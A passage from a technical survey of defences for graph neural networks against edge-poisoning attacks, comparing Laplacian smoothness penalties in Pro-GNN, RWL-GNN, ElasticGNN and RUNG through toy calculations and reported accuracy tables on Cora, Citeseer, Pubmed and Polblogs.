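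*How to learn a graph from smooth signals* (Kalofolias, 2016) shows why minimising the energy so strongly favours graphs with few edges. The energy is itself a sparsity penalty on the adjacency matrix, and it penalises an edge's weight more the further apart the features of its two nodes are. Adding an ordinary sparsity penalty has the same effect as adding a constant to every squared distance.

**Closeness to the observed graph.** Jin and colleagues add ‖A − S‖²_F, the sum of squared differences between the observed adjacency matrix A and the learned one S. With only this term and λ times the plain energy, each edge has its own solution:

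S_uv = max(0, 1 − λ‖x_u − x_v‖²/4) for linked pairs, and S_uv = 0 for all others.

At λ = 4/3, the toy graph's edges with squared distance 1 keep weight 2/3, those with squared distance 2 keep 1/3, and edge ae gets 0. The natural cross-class edge cf gets the same weight as the same-class edges bc and ef. This objective never adds an edge, so it cannot restore one that an attacker deleted. Runwal and colleagues instead measure closeness between the two Laplacians, which also penalises changes in a node's degree.

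In *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations*, Dong, Thanou and colleagues (2014) fix the total edge weight by requiring the degrees to sum to the number of nodes. With this constraint alone, as Kalofolias points out, the minimum puts all the weight on the pair of nodes with the smallest distance, so Dong and colleagues also penalise the sum of the squared entries of L, which spreads the weight over more edges.

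**A log-degree term.** Kalofolias minimises

Σ_{u,v} W_uv ‖x_u − x_v‖² − α Σ_u log d_u + β‖W‖²_F,

where W holds the edge weights and d_u is the total weight at node u. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as a degree approaches zero, so every node keeps some connection. Because the term acts on degrees, individual edges can still disappear. With β = 0, the solution is very sparse and resembles a graph that links each node to its nearest neighbour in feature space. Raising β gives more edges.

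The log-degree term can replace the log-determinant and takes much less computation. Egilmez and colleagues prove that an objective with the log-degrees is a lower bound on the exact objective. In the clean toy graph, the product of the degrees is 144 and the pseudo-determinant is 54.

### Fixing the graph or fixing the features

The energy depends on both a graph and a signal, and researchers have used it to solve for either one. The older approach fixes the graph and solves for a smooth signal. In *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003) hold the labelled nodes at their class labels, 1 or 0, and choose values for the other nodes that minimise the energy. At the minimum, each unlabelled node's value is the average of its neighbours' values. It is also the probability that a random walk from the node reaches a node labelled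 1 before one labelled 0. The simplest decision rule assigns a node to class 1 when its value is above ½.

Suppose that only a (class P, value 1) and d (class Q, value 0) have labels in the toy graph. The other four nodes get these values:

| Toy graph | b (P) | c (P) | e (Q) | f (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| With ae | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| With ae and be | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

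In the clean graph, all four are on the correct side of ½. One injected edge moves e almost to ½, and a second moves it to the wrong side. The calculation doesn't use features once the graph is given, so nothing counteracts the bad edges.

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty warned that one should not "fully trust" the graph, because edge weights are often poorly estimated. They were concerned with error rather than attack. Their graphs linked data points, such as scanned digits, that had similar features. They proposed adjusting the predictions to match the known class proportions and tuning the weights.

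Belkin and colleagues' manifold regularisation also uses a given graph. It adds fᵀLf to the training loss of an ordinary classifier, where f holds the classifier's outputs on labelled and unlabelled points. The method assumes that points close together in the structure of the data have similar class probabilities. Partly because this assumption may fail, they keep a second penalty that doesn't involve the graph. Defences that smooth a model's outputs over the graph they receive derive from this approach and also rely on the edges.

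The opposite approach fixes the features and infers the graph. Dong and colleagues alternate between finding the graph on which the current signals are smoothest, subject to the constraints above, and slightly smoothing the signals on that graph to remove noise. They tested the method on three kinds of artificial graph with 20 nodes, using 100 signals drawn from their own Gaussian model. They scored it by F-measure, which combines the share of inferred edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. The scores were 0.85, 0.72 and 0.93, compared with 0.82, 0.72 and 0.84 for an earlier method that keeps a log-determinant.

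These signals were smooth by design, and the method depends on that smoothness. *Learning Graphs from Smooth and Graph-Stationary Signals with Hidden Variables* (2021) found that a related method recovered edges noticeably less well as signals increased in frequency and became less smooth.

Holding the graph fixed means trusting its edges, while holding the features fixed means trusting them and assuming that neighbours are alike. When an attacker can only change edges, the second approach is the natural starting point for a defence, and Jin and colleagues explicitly assume unaltered features. That assumption fails in a graph injection attack, where the attacker chooses the new nodes' features.

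Kalofolias noted that one can start from a noisy graph and alternate between the two problems. Robust training similarly compromises by treating the features as reliable and the observed edges as partly reliable. In the toy calculation, λ controls the balance. At λ = 0 the defender keeps the observed graph unchanged, and at λ = 4 the defender removes every edge, because even the most similar linked pairs have a squared distance of 1.

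## Learning a cleaned graph with a Laplacian penalty

In the toy calculation above, λ controlled how far the defender trusted the features over the observed edges. Jin and colleagues built the same trade-off into GCN training with Pro-GNN (Property GNN), which estimates the adjacency matrix together with the classifier's weights. This approach is known as graph structure learning. Pro-GNN is designed for attacks that change edges before training.

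### The five terms

Pro-GNN searches for a matrix S of edge weights and a set of classifier weights θ that together minimise

‖A − S‖²_F + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖_* + γ·L_GNN(θ, S) + λ tr(XᵀL̂X).

A is the observed adjacency matrix, which may contain injected edges. S must be symmetric, with entries between 0 and 1. L̂ is the normalised Laplacian of S, and the four Greek letters are the weights on the terms.

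- ‖A − S‖²_F keeps the learned graph close to the observed one. Attackers have small budgets, so most observed edges should be genuine.
- α‖S‖₁ adds up all the entries of S and favours graphs with few edges.
- β‖S‖_* adds up the singular values of S, a sum known as the nuclear norm. Reducing it pushes S towards low rank.
- γ·L_GNN is the classifier's training loss on the labelled nodes, computed with S instead of A. If a lighter edge makes the labelled nodes easier to classify, this term lowers its weight.
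- λ tr(XᵀL̂X) is the Laplacian penalty.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows such that none is a linear combination of the others. In a graph of tight groups, members of a group have nearly the same neighbours, so their rows in the adjacency matrix are nearly identical and the rank is low. If we remove cf from the toy graph and give every node a self-loop, the two triangles produce only two distinct rows, so the rank is 2. Adding the natural edge cf raises the rank to 4, and then adding the injected edge ae raises it to 6, the maximum for six nodes. Pro-GNN leaves out the self-loops, but the idea is the same. Jin and colleagues found that Metattack quickly raises the rank of a real graph, and that deleting injected edges lowers it faster than deleting normal ones. Rank can be computed without node features, so this property also applies to Polblogs. However, a natural cross-class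 edge can raise the rank as much as an injected one, as cf does in the toy graph.

### How the algorithm alternates

The ℓ1 norm has no gradient where an entry is zero, and the nuclear norm has none where a singular value is zero. Pro-GNN uses these norms to produce such zeros, so it handles them with proximal steps. Given a matrix Z, a proximal step finds the matrix that best balances closeness to Z against a small norm. Both norms have a simple formula for this matrix, given in steps 3 and 4 below, where η is the learning rate for S.

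1. Start with S = A and random classifier weights.
2. Take one gradient step on S, using the closeness term, the classifier loss and the Laplacian penalty.
3. Decompose S into its singular values and vectors, subtract ηβ from each singular value, replace negative results with zero, and multiply the parts back together.
4. Move every entry of S towards zero by ηα, stopping at zero.
5. Average S with its transpose to make it symmetric, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.
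6. Hold S fixed and take a few gradient steps on the classifier weights. Then return to step 2.

The closeness term pulls S back towards A in every round, so an edge that has lost its weight can regain it if the other terms change. Step 3 can give weight to pairs of nodes that had no edge, because rebuilding a matrix from shrunken singular values usually makes some of its zero entries nonzero. Step 4 then removes the smallest of these new entries.

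### What the penalty does to one edge

The previous section gave the learned weight of an edge under closeness and the plain Laplacian penalty alone. Adding sparsity, but still leaving out the low-rank term and the classifier loss, changes the formula only slightly. Let s be the learned weight of the pair uv, and δ the squared distance between the features of u and v. The pair fills two entries of S, so the closeness term contributes 2(A_uv − s)² and the sparsity term 2αs. The Dirichlet energy counts each edge once and contributes λδs. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

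4(s − A_uv) + 2α + λδ = 0, so s = A_uv − α/2 − λδ/4,

clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

An observed edge therefore gets the weight 1 − α/2 − λδ/4, and an absent edge stays at 0. The sparsity term lowers the weight of every observed edge by the same amount, while the Laplacian penalty lowers it more for edges between dissimilar nodes. An edge disappears once δ reaches (4 − 2α)/λ. This is like pruning at a distance threshold, except that the weights of the remaining edges also fall linearly with δ.

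In the attacked toy graph, the earlier setting (α = 0 and λ = 4/3) removes ae and weakens the genuine edges. If each node averages its own score with its neighbours' scores using these weights, a's average is 1.43, compared with 0.75 on the attacked graph and 1.33 on the clean one. Node e returns to its clean value of −1.33. Node c's average also rises, from 0.75 to 1, because its natural cross-class neighbour f now has an edge weight of only 1/3.

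An attacker who avoids ae could add the edge af or the edge be instead. The penalty removes af, which a Jaccard filter with a threshold of 0 would keep. But it leaves the edge be with a weight of 1/3, the same as the genuine edge bc.

The gap between the two groups is smaller with real word lists. Two papers with 20 words each and none in common have δ = 40, and two that share four words have δ = 32. At λ = 0.1 and α = 0, the penalty removes the edge between the unrelated papers but also cuts the edge between the related ones to 0.2. A paper with four neighbours at that weight would take 44% of its average from them, instead of 80%. A strong penalty therefore moves the GCN towards a feature-only baseline even when it keeps the genuine edges.

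Pro-GNN uses the normalised Laplacian, which changes the result for absent edges. A new edge raises the degree of both its endpoints, which scales down their features at all their other edges and can lower the total energy. If an attacker deletes ab from the clean toy graph, the normalised penalty gives it a weight of about 0.06 when λ = 4/3, α = 0 and all other weights are fixed. So the penalty can in principle restore a deleted edge, but here it recovers only a small part of the original weight of 1.

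### What the penalty added in the 2020 experiments

Jin and colleagues ran Pro-GNN with and without the Laplacian penalty on graphs that Metattack had poisoned. They trained on 10% of the nodes, tuned on another 10% and tested on the rest. The table gives the percentage of Cora's test nodes that each method classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Edges changed | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN, λ = 0 | Pro-GNN |
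|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 65.7 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 69.7 |

The penalty made little difference at attack budgets up to 15%, and accuracy was slightly better without it on the clean graph and at a 5% budget. It helped under heavy attack, raising accuracy by 13 points at 25%. The gain at 20% is less certain because the scores without the penalty had a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

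The feature-only baseline scored 62.1% on Cora, whatever the attacker did to the edges. At a 25% budget, the GCN, GCN-Jaccard and Pro-GNN without the penalty all scored lower than that, so a defender would have done better using only the features. Only the full Pro-GNN still benefited from the edges.

The other graphs give a less favourable picture of the penalty. These are the scores at a 25% budget:

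| Graph | GCN | Feature-only | Pro-GNN, λ = 0 | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| Pubmed | 75.5 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | 51.8 | 63.2 | – |

On Pubmed, Pro-GNN's accuracy with and without the penalty differed by at most 0.1 points at every budget. Without the penalty, accuracy was within a point of its level on the clean graph, so the penalty had almost no room to improve it. The Pubmed attack was also a less computationally demanding approximation of Metattack. Polblogs has no features, so Pro-GNN ran without the Laplacian penalty there, but it still raised accuracy from 73.1% to 93.3% at a 5% budget.

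Jin and colleagues also tested the terms one at a time, each combined with the closeness term. The low-rank term did best, and the Laplacian penalty also beat the GCN by a wide margin. The classifier loss helped mainly under light attacks and sparsity mainly under heavy ones. The terms interact, since low rank was the strongest single term, yet removing the Laplacian penalty from the full method lowered accuracy by 13 points on Cora.

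On Cora with a 10% budget, moderate values of the penalty weight λ raised accuracy and large ones lowered it sharply, as one would expect if the learned graph was losing genuine edges. The best λ for one dataset is a poor guide to the best λ for another because the penalty depends on feature scale, and doubling every feature value quadruples every squared distance.

After training, injected edges had much smaller weights than normal edges on both Pubmed and Polblogs. The Laplacian penalty cannot have caused this difference on Polblogs. All these results come from transfer attacks, and attacks aimed at Pro-GNN itself do more damage.

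### A retest without the penalty

Zhu and colleagues later ran Pro-GNN on Cora with a 20% Metattack budget and measured 45.1% accuracy, far below the 73.3% in the original paper. Both studies used the 2,485-node version of Cora, the same variant of Metattack and the same shares of training, validation and test nodes. The most important difference is that Zhu and colleagues' published settings list λ as 0, so they tested Pro-GNN without its Laplacian penalty. The fair comparison is therefore with the 68.8% that the original paper reported without the penalty.

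| Cora, 20% Metattack | Jin and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.6 | 32.0 |
| Pro-GNN, λ = 0 | 68.8 | 45.1 |
| Pro-GNN with the penalty | 73.3 | not tested |
| Feature-only | 62.1 | 64.6 |

That leaves a gap of almost 24 points. Much of it probably comes from the attack, which hurt the undefended GCN far more in the retest. Pro-GNN without the penalty beat the GCN in the same study by 9 points in the original experiments and by 13 in the retest. The tuning also differed. Jin and colleagues tuned Pro-GNN on validation data, while Zhu and colleagues list one setting for all their graphs. Their result is an average over three poisoned graphs, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

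In the retest, Pro-GNN's other terms defended poorly without the penalty. On Cora, Pro-GNN scored about 19 points below the feature-only baseline. On Citeseer it reached 46.6%, below both the undefended GCN (49.4%) and the feature-only baseline (67.7%). GNNGuard, which scores edges by feature similarity, reached 74.2% on the same poisoned Cora graphs. The two methods differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that feature similarity was still a useful signal on those graphs and that Pro-GNN lost accuracy by not using it.

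The two studies also chose different targets for Nettack. Jin and colleagues attacked nodes with more than ten neighbours and changed at most five edges per target, so the changes could rarely outweigh the genuine neighbours. With five changes per target on Citeseer, Pro-GNN beat the GCN by 23 points. Zhu and colleagues attacked three sets of 60 randomly chosen nodes and allowed as many changes to each target as it had neighbours. On Cora, Pro-GNN (again with λ = 0) scored 48.9%, the GCN 18.3% and the feature-only baseline 64.4%.

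### RWL-GNN: closeness and smoothness only

If the Laplacian penalty does so much under heavy attack, a defender might manage without the sparsity and low-rank terms. RWL-GNN, the method of Runwal and colleagues, drops both. It learns a Laplacian matrix Φ by minimising

L_GNN + α‖Φ − Φₙ‖²_F + β tr(XᵀΦX),

where Φₙ is the Laplacian of the observed graph. In this formula α is the weight of the closeness term and β the weight of the Laplacian penalty, which uses the plain Laplacian.

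This closeness term also penalises changes in degree, so the formula for a single edge changes. Leaving out the classifier loss and minimising over one edge weight w gives

w_uv = A_uv − βδ/(4α) + (r_u + r_v)/2, or 0 if this is negative.

Here r_u is the total weight that node u has lost compared with the observed graph. When the penalty weakens one of a node's edges, the last part of the formula gives some weight back to its other edges. It can also create a new edge if both endpoints have lost a lot of weight and have similar features.

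On the attacked toy graph with β/α = 4/3, RWL-GNN gives the injected edge ae a weight of 0.51 and the natural edge cf a weight of 0.77. The six same-class edges get weights between 0.70 and 1.09. At the same strength, the simplified Pro-GNN objective removed ae but also reduced the weight of every genuine edge by at least a third. RWL-GNN needs a stronger penalty to delete an edge, but it does less harm to the rest of the graph.

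Runwal and colleagues tested a joint version, which alternates between updating the graph and the classifier, and a two-stage version, which first learns the graph and then trains a GCN on it. The table also includes a two-stage version of Pro-GNN that Jin and colleagues had tried earlier. All figures are accuracies on Cora after Metattack.

| Edges changed | Pro-GNN | Pro-GNN, two-stage | RWL-GNN | RWL-GNN, two-stage |
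|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0 | 73.3 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| 5% | 82.3 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| 15% | 76.4 | 75.4 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| 25% | 69.7 | 70.6 | 75.6 | 76.5 |

On the clean graph, learning the graph first lowered Pro-GNN's accuracy by about ten points but did not hurt RWL-GNN. Under heavy attack, RWL-GNN beat Pro-GNN on Cora, though it is a much simpler method. On Citeseer, Pro-GNN did better at every budget except 25%, where two-stage RWL-GNN scored 71.4% against 69.0%. Two-stage RWL-GNN scored only 70.8% on the clean Citeseer graph, so differences of a point or so mean little.

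These results suggest that closeness and the Laplacian penalty are enough on Cora. The evidence would be stronger if Runwal and colleagues had also reported RWL-GNN with β = 0. They used the validation nodes to choose β, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 and was larger for heavier attacks. A defender with few labels could not tune β as well.

RWL-GNN is also cheaper. Runwal and colleagues timed 200 rounds of training on Cora:

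| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| GCN | 2.2 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 12.3 |
| RWL-GNN, two-stage | 18.6 |
| GNNGuard | 39.6 |
| RWL-GNN, joint | 90.9 |
| Pro-GNN | 220.3 |

Pro-GNN is slow mainly because it decomposes the whole matrix S in every round, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Pubmed has about eight times as many nodes as the reduced Cora graph, so each decomposition takes about 500 times as much work. S also takes a lot of memory because it has an entry for every ordered pair of nodes, 6 million for Cora and 389 million for Pubmed. Jin and colleagues ran Pro-GNN on Pubmed, but Zhu and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried it on a graphics card with 24 GB. RWL-GNN avoids the decomposition but still learns a weight for every unordered pair of nodes, about 194 million on Pubmed.

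### Comparing the learned graph with longer paths

The closeness term has an obvious weakness, which is that it pulls the learned graph towards a graph that contains the injected edges. Yang and colleagues keep all of Pro-GNN's other terms, including the Laplacian penalty where features exist, and replace the closeness term with

Σ_k η_k ‖Ŝ − Âᵏ‖²_F, for k = 1, 2, 3.

Â is the GCN's averaging matrix for the observed graph, and Ŝ is the corresponding matrix for the learned graph. An entry of Â² is large when many two-step paths link two nodes, which usually means they share neighbours. The weights η_k set how much each path length counts.

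In the attacked toy graph, the ends of every same-class edge share a neighbour, but the ends of ae and cf do not. The entry of Â² is 0.125 for both ae and cf and between 0.21 and 0.24 for the same-class edges. The second-order term therefore favours same-class edges without using features, but it treats the natural cross-class edge cf exactly like the injected edge ae. It can also add edges. If an attacker deletes ab, a and b still share the neighbour c, so the term gives the pair some weight. It also gives weight to a and f, which are in different classes but share the neighbours c and e once the attacker has added ae.

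Yang and colleagues justify the longer paths by arguing that an attacker can change only a small fraction of them. This is doubtful, because the more steps a path has, the more likely it is to cross an injected edge. If a 5% attack spreads its edges evenly, about 5% of the graph's edges are injected, but about 9% of two-step paths and 14% of three-step paths cross at least one of them. A better justification is that the affected paths are spread over many pairs of nodes, so few of them connect any one wrong pair.

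The method helped most on Polblogs, which has no node features. Under Metattack with a 25% budget, accuracy there rose from 63.2% for Pro-GNN to 83.0%. The gains on Cora (69.7% to 71.5%) and Citeseer (69.0% to 70.8%) were about as large as the variation between runs. When Yang and colleagues used one path length at a time, ordinary closeness (k = 1) worked best under light attacks but did worse than k = 2 and k = 3 under heavy ones.

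In each setting, their Pro-GNN score matches the 2020 result for whichever version did better, with or without the Laplacian penalty. On Cora at budgets of 0% and 5%, the version without the penalty did better. The Pro-GNN scores that Runwal and colleagues report also match the 2020 paper, so neither table adds an independent test of Pro-GNN.

### A 2026 method that drops the penalty

More recent work has kept parts of Pro-GNN's objective but applied them elsewhere. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, train a generative model that adds artificial labelled nodes to the attacked graph and connects them to the existing nodes. The attacked graph keeps all its edges, including the injected ones, but the new nodes dilute the attack and give the classifier more labels to learn from. On Citeseer, for example, adding 785 edges reduces the share of injected edges from 25% of the original edges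 to about 20.6% of the enlarged total.

The generator has no Laplacian penalty. It learns to mask some of the observed edges, and it applies a sparsity term to the edges it produces and a low-rank term to the nodes' internal vectors instead of the adjacency matrix. Wang and colleagues justify the low-rank term without assuming that linked nodes are alike. In their experiment, the strongest directions of the internal vectors carried more information about the labels than about the attack.

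The method works with any classifier, including Pro-GNN. The table gives accuracy after a 25% Metattack, without and with the artificial nodes. SG-GSR comes from *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement*.

| Classifier | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5 → 61.4 | 56.9 → 62.8 | 75.5 → 81.5 |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7 → 72.3 | 69.0 → 70.2 | 86.8 → 87.6 |
| SG-GSR | 77.8 → 79.1 | 72.7 → 75.3 | 87.2 → 88.6 |

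Even with artificial nodes, a GCN scored 8 points lower on Cora than Pro-GNN did without them, and slightly lower than the feature-only baseline in the 2020 experiments (62.1%). Without artificial nodes, SG-GSR scored higher than Pro-GNN on all three graphs, by 8 points on Cora and by less than half a point on Pubmed. Some of the gain from artificial nodes is unrelated to attacks, since they also raised the GCN's accuracy on the clean Cora graph by 1.7 points.

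When Wang and colleagues removed the sparsity term from the generator, the GCN's accuracy on the attacked Cora graph fell from 61.4% to 56.7%. Removing the low-rank term reduced it only to 60.0%.

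## Smoothing the model's representations on a graph that may be poisoned

Pro-GNN and RWL-GNN keep the features fixed and change the graph. A model can instead keep the graph fixed and smooth the vectors it computes for the nodes. Every layer of an ordinary GCN already does this, so on an attacked graph it makes the vectors of two nodes joined by an injected edge more alike. The later models ElasticGNN and RUNG keep the smoothing but limit how much a very dissimilar neighbour can influence a node's vector.

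### Graph convolution as denoising

Suppose each row of X is a noisy version of a node's true vector, and F holds the true vectors. If the true vectors vary little across edges, a reasonable estimate of F minimises

‖F − X‖²_F + c · tr(FᵀLF).

The first term keeps F close to X, and the second is the Laplacian penalty, now applied to F. Under the Gaussian model behind the Laplacian prior, if X equals F plus Gaussian noise of variance c, the F that minimizes this objective is also the most probable F given X. The objective treats the graph as fixed, so an attacker who adds edges changes the prior.

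Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, showed that a graph convolution is one step towards this minimum. They use the normalised Laplacian with self-loops, L̃ = I − Â, where Â is the GCN's averaging matrix. The derivation takes four lines:

1. The gradient of the objective is 2(F − X) + 2cL̃F.
2. At the starting point F = X, the first part is zero and 2cL̃X remains.
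3. A gradient step of size b gives X − 2bcL̃X, which equals (1 − 2bc)X + 2bcÂX.
4. With b = 1/(2c), the first term vanishes and the result is ÂX.

That is the averaging step of a GCN layer. The constant c cancels, and the closeness term has no effect because the step starts at X. The next layer uses its input as the new X, so no term keeps the output of a deep GCN close to the original features.

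A related model, APPNP, keeps the closeness term. It uses a feature-only network to compute a prediction X for every node, then repeats F ← αX + (1 − α)ÂF, where α = 1/(1 + c), so each round mixes some of X back in. Ma, Liu and colleagues prove that these rounds are gradient steps on the same objective. They also show that graph attention networks approximately solve a version in which c differs from node to node. *Understanding Graph Neural Networks from Graph Signal Denoising Perspectives* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result and describes attention as denoising the edge weights.

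### What the prior does on a poisoned graph

Repeated averaging shrinks each pattern on the graph at its own rate. *Adapting to Heterophilic Graph Data with Structure-Guided Neighbor Discovery* (2025) shows that an L-layer GCN without its nonlinearity multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ of L̃ by (1 − λ)ᴸ. Patterns that change slowly along edges survive, and the others fade.

In the clean toy graph, the pattern that separates the two classes keeps 86% of its size in each layer. Adding the edge ae reduces this to 70%. After two layers, 74% of the class difference would remain in the clean graph but only 49% in the attacked one. Deeper models lose more because every layer uses the injected edge again.

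The squared difference in the penalty makes this worse. If the vectors at the two ends of an edge are a distance y apart, the edge contributes ½y² to the energy (the factor ½ only simplifies the algebra). The slope of that curve, y, is the strength with which the edge pulls its two ends together, so the pull grows in proportion to the distance. The genuine edge ab has a squared distance of 1 and pulls with strength 1. The injected edge ae has a squared distance of 3 and pulls with strength 1.73. The edge whose ends differ most therefore has the most influence on a node, which helps an attacker looking for the neighbour that will move the target furthest.

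### Squared, absolute and bounded penalties

The remedy comes from robust statistics, which replaces the square with a function that grows more slowly. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks*, add a penalty on the distance y itself, here called the absolute penalty. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, use a bounded penalty, known in statistics as the minimax concave penalty:

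ρ(y) = y − y²/(2γ) for y < γ, and ρ(y) = γ/2 for y ≥ γ,

where γ is a threshold that the user sets.

Plotted against y, the squared penalty is a parabola, which gets steeper as y grows. The absolute penalty is a straight line from the origin. The bounded penalty starts with the same slope as that line, then flattens until it is constant from γ onwards. *Unrolling Nonconvex Graph Total Variation for Image Denoising* (2025) uses the same bounded penalty and writes it as the absolute value minus a Huber function, which begins as a parabola and continues as a line of slope 1. Beyond γ, the absolute value and the Huber function have the same slope, so their difference is constant.

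All three penalties lead to repeated weighted averaging. An edge's weight is its pull divided by its distance y, and the model recomputes the weights after each round. The squared penalty gives every edge a weight of 1, the absolute penalty gives 1/y, and the bounded penalty gives 1/y − 1/γ, or 0 once y reaches γ. The table shows the attacked toy graph with γ = √3.

| Squared distance | Edges | Squared: pull, weight | Absolute: pull, weight | Bounded: pull, weight |
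|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab, ac, de, df | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| 2 | bc, ef, cf | 1.41, 1 | 1, 0.71 | 0.18, 0.13 |
| 3 | ae (injected) | 1.73, 1 | 1, 0.58 | 0, 0 |

Suppose node a averages its own score, with weight 1, and its neighbours' scores, with the weights in the table. Its average is 0.75 under the squared penalty, 0.96 under the absolute one and 1.54 under the bounded one. Without the edge ae the values would be 1.33, 1.33 and 1.54, so the attack lowers a's average by 0.58, 0.38 and 0. However, the bounded penalty also cuts the weight of the genuine edges bc and ef to 0.13, the same as that of the natural cross-class edge cf.

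An absolute penalty limits the pull of each edge, but the pulls of several edges add up. Suppose a node's genuine neighbours have values spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the injected ones have values near 8. Minimising the squared penalty gives the mean, and minimising the absolute penalty gives the median. If 15% of the neighbours are injected, the mean is 1.2 and the median is about 0.2. At 45%, the mean is 3.6 and the median is 1.3. Hou and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional version with the same shares of outliers. As the share rose, the estimate from the absolute penalty drifted further from the truth. The estimate from a bounded penalty stayed close to the truth until outliers were in the majority, and then moved to the outliers.

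### ElasticGNN

ElasticGNN minimises the sum of a closeness term, a squared penalty with weight λ₂ and an absolute penalty with weight λ₁. As in APPNP, it starts from feature-only predictions. It then gives each edge a vector of its own, which builds up the difference between the edge's two ends, and repeats these steps:

1. Average each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors and mix in the feature-only prediction, as APPNP does.
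2. Correct the result using the edge vectors from the previous round.
3. Add the remaining difference across each edge to that edge's vector.
4. Shorten any edge vector longer than λ₁ to length λ₁.
5. Redo the correction with the shortened vectors.

Step 4 limits the pull. With λ₁ = 0, the edge vectors disappear and the model becomes APPNP. With λ₂ above zero, the squared penalty remains, so an edge's total pull still grows with the difference between its endpoints.

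The absolute penalty pulls similar nodes together more strongly than the squared one does, so it removes many small differences and leaves the large ones in place. In the model's final vectors for Cora, 37% of edges had a difference below 0.1, compared with 2% for APPNP. The average difference across cross-class edges was 2.03 times that across same-class edges, compared with 1.57 for APPNP. This ratio was 1.94 on Citeseer and 1.79 on Pubmed, compared with 1.35 and 1.43 for APPNP.

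Liu and colleagues tested several versions on graphs that Metattack had poisoned, training on 10% of the nodes and averaging over ten runs. The table compares their accuracy on Cora with Pro-GNN's scores from the 2020 experiments. The GCN scores in the two studies agree at every budget up to 15%, so the comparison is probably fair.

| Edges changed | GCN | Squared only | Absolute only | Both | Pro-GNN |
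|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 72.2 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 73.3 |

Up to a 15% budget, ElasticGNN matched Pro-GNN without deleting edges or learning a new graph. At 15%, the version with only the squared penalty already gained 7 of the 12 points over the GCN, so most of the advantage doesn't come from the absolute penalty. That version differs from a GCN mainly in taking more averaging steps and mixing the feature-only prediction back in at each step.

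Results on the other graphs are mixed. On Citeseer with a 20% budget, every version scored between 64.7% and 64.9%, so the absolute penalty added nothing. On Polblogs at 20%, the squared penalty alone gave 65.5%, the absolute penalty alone 68.7% and the two together 77.5%. Polblogs has no node features, but the model learns a vector for each blog and can smooth those vectors. At a 5% budget, ElasticGNN reached 83.0% on Polblogs, while Pro-GNN reached 93.3% with its low-rank term.

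Learned attention offered less protection. On Cora, a graph attention network did better than the GCN at budgets up to 15%, but at 20% they were nearly equal (59.9% and 60.0%).

### RUNG

RUNG (Robust Unbiased Aggregation) replaces the square in APPNP's objective with the bounded penalty. A feature-only network computes a starting vector f⁽⁰⁾ for each node, and ten averaging layers follow. Each layer measures the distance across every edge,

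y_ij = ‖f_i/√d_i − f_j/√d_j‖,

sets the edge's weight to w_ij = max(0, 1/y_ij − 1/γ), and updates every node:

f_i ← (Σ_j w_ij f_j/√(d_i d_j) + λf_i⁽⁰⁾) / (Σ_j w_ij/d_i + λ).

If every w_ij is 1, this is APPNP. If γ is infinite, the weight is 1/y_ij, which gives the absolute penalty. Unlike the other two, the bounded penalty is not convex, so the objective can have several local minima. Hou and colleagues prove that no layer increases the objective, but the model may still not reach the lowest minimum, and the result can depend on the starting vectors.

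APPNP, the absolute version (RUNG-ℓ1) and RUNG share one design, so comparing them isolates the effect of the penalty. Hou and colleagues used a gradient-based attack that targets the defended model itself and changes edges after training. This table gives accuracy over all test nodes of Cora-ML, averaged over five random splits.

| Model | Penalty | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
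| APPNP | squared | 86.3 | 75.8 | 69.7 | 60.3 | 49.0 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | absolute | 85.8 | 78.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 59.8 |
| RUNG | bounded | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 |
| Feature-only | none | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

An undefended GCN scored 60.9% at a 20% budget, slightly more than APPNP. The closeness term that helped so much against Metattack did not help against an attacker who knew the model. At a 20% budget, switching to the absolute penalty gained 8 points, and the bounded penalty gained another 4. At 5%, the bounded penalty gained only half a point over the absolute one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that RUNG's advantage is larger at large budgets.

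The penalties differ much more clearly under attacks on single nodes. For these attacks, the budget is a percentage of the target's number of neighbours, and accuracy is the share of attacked nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 84.7 | 50.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
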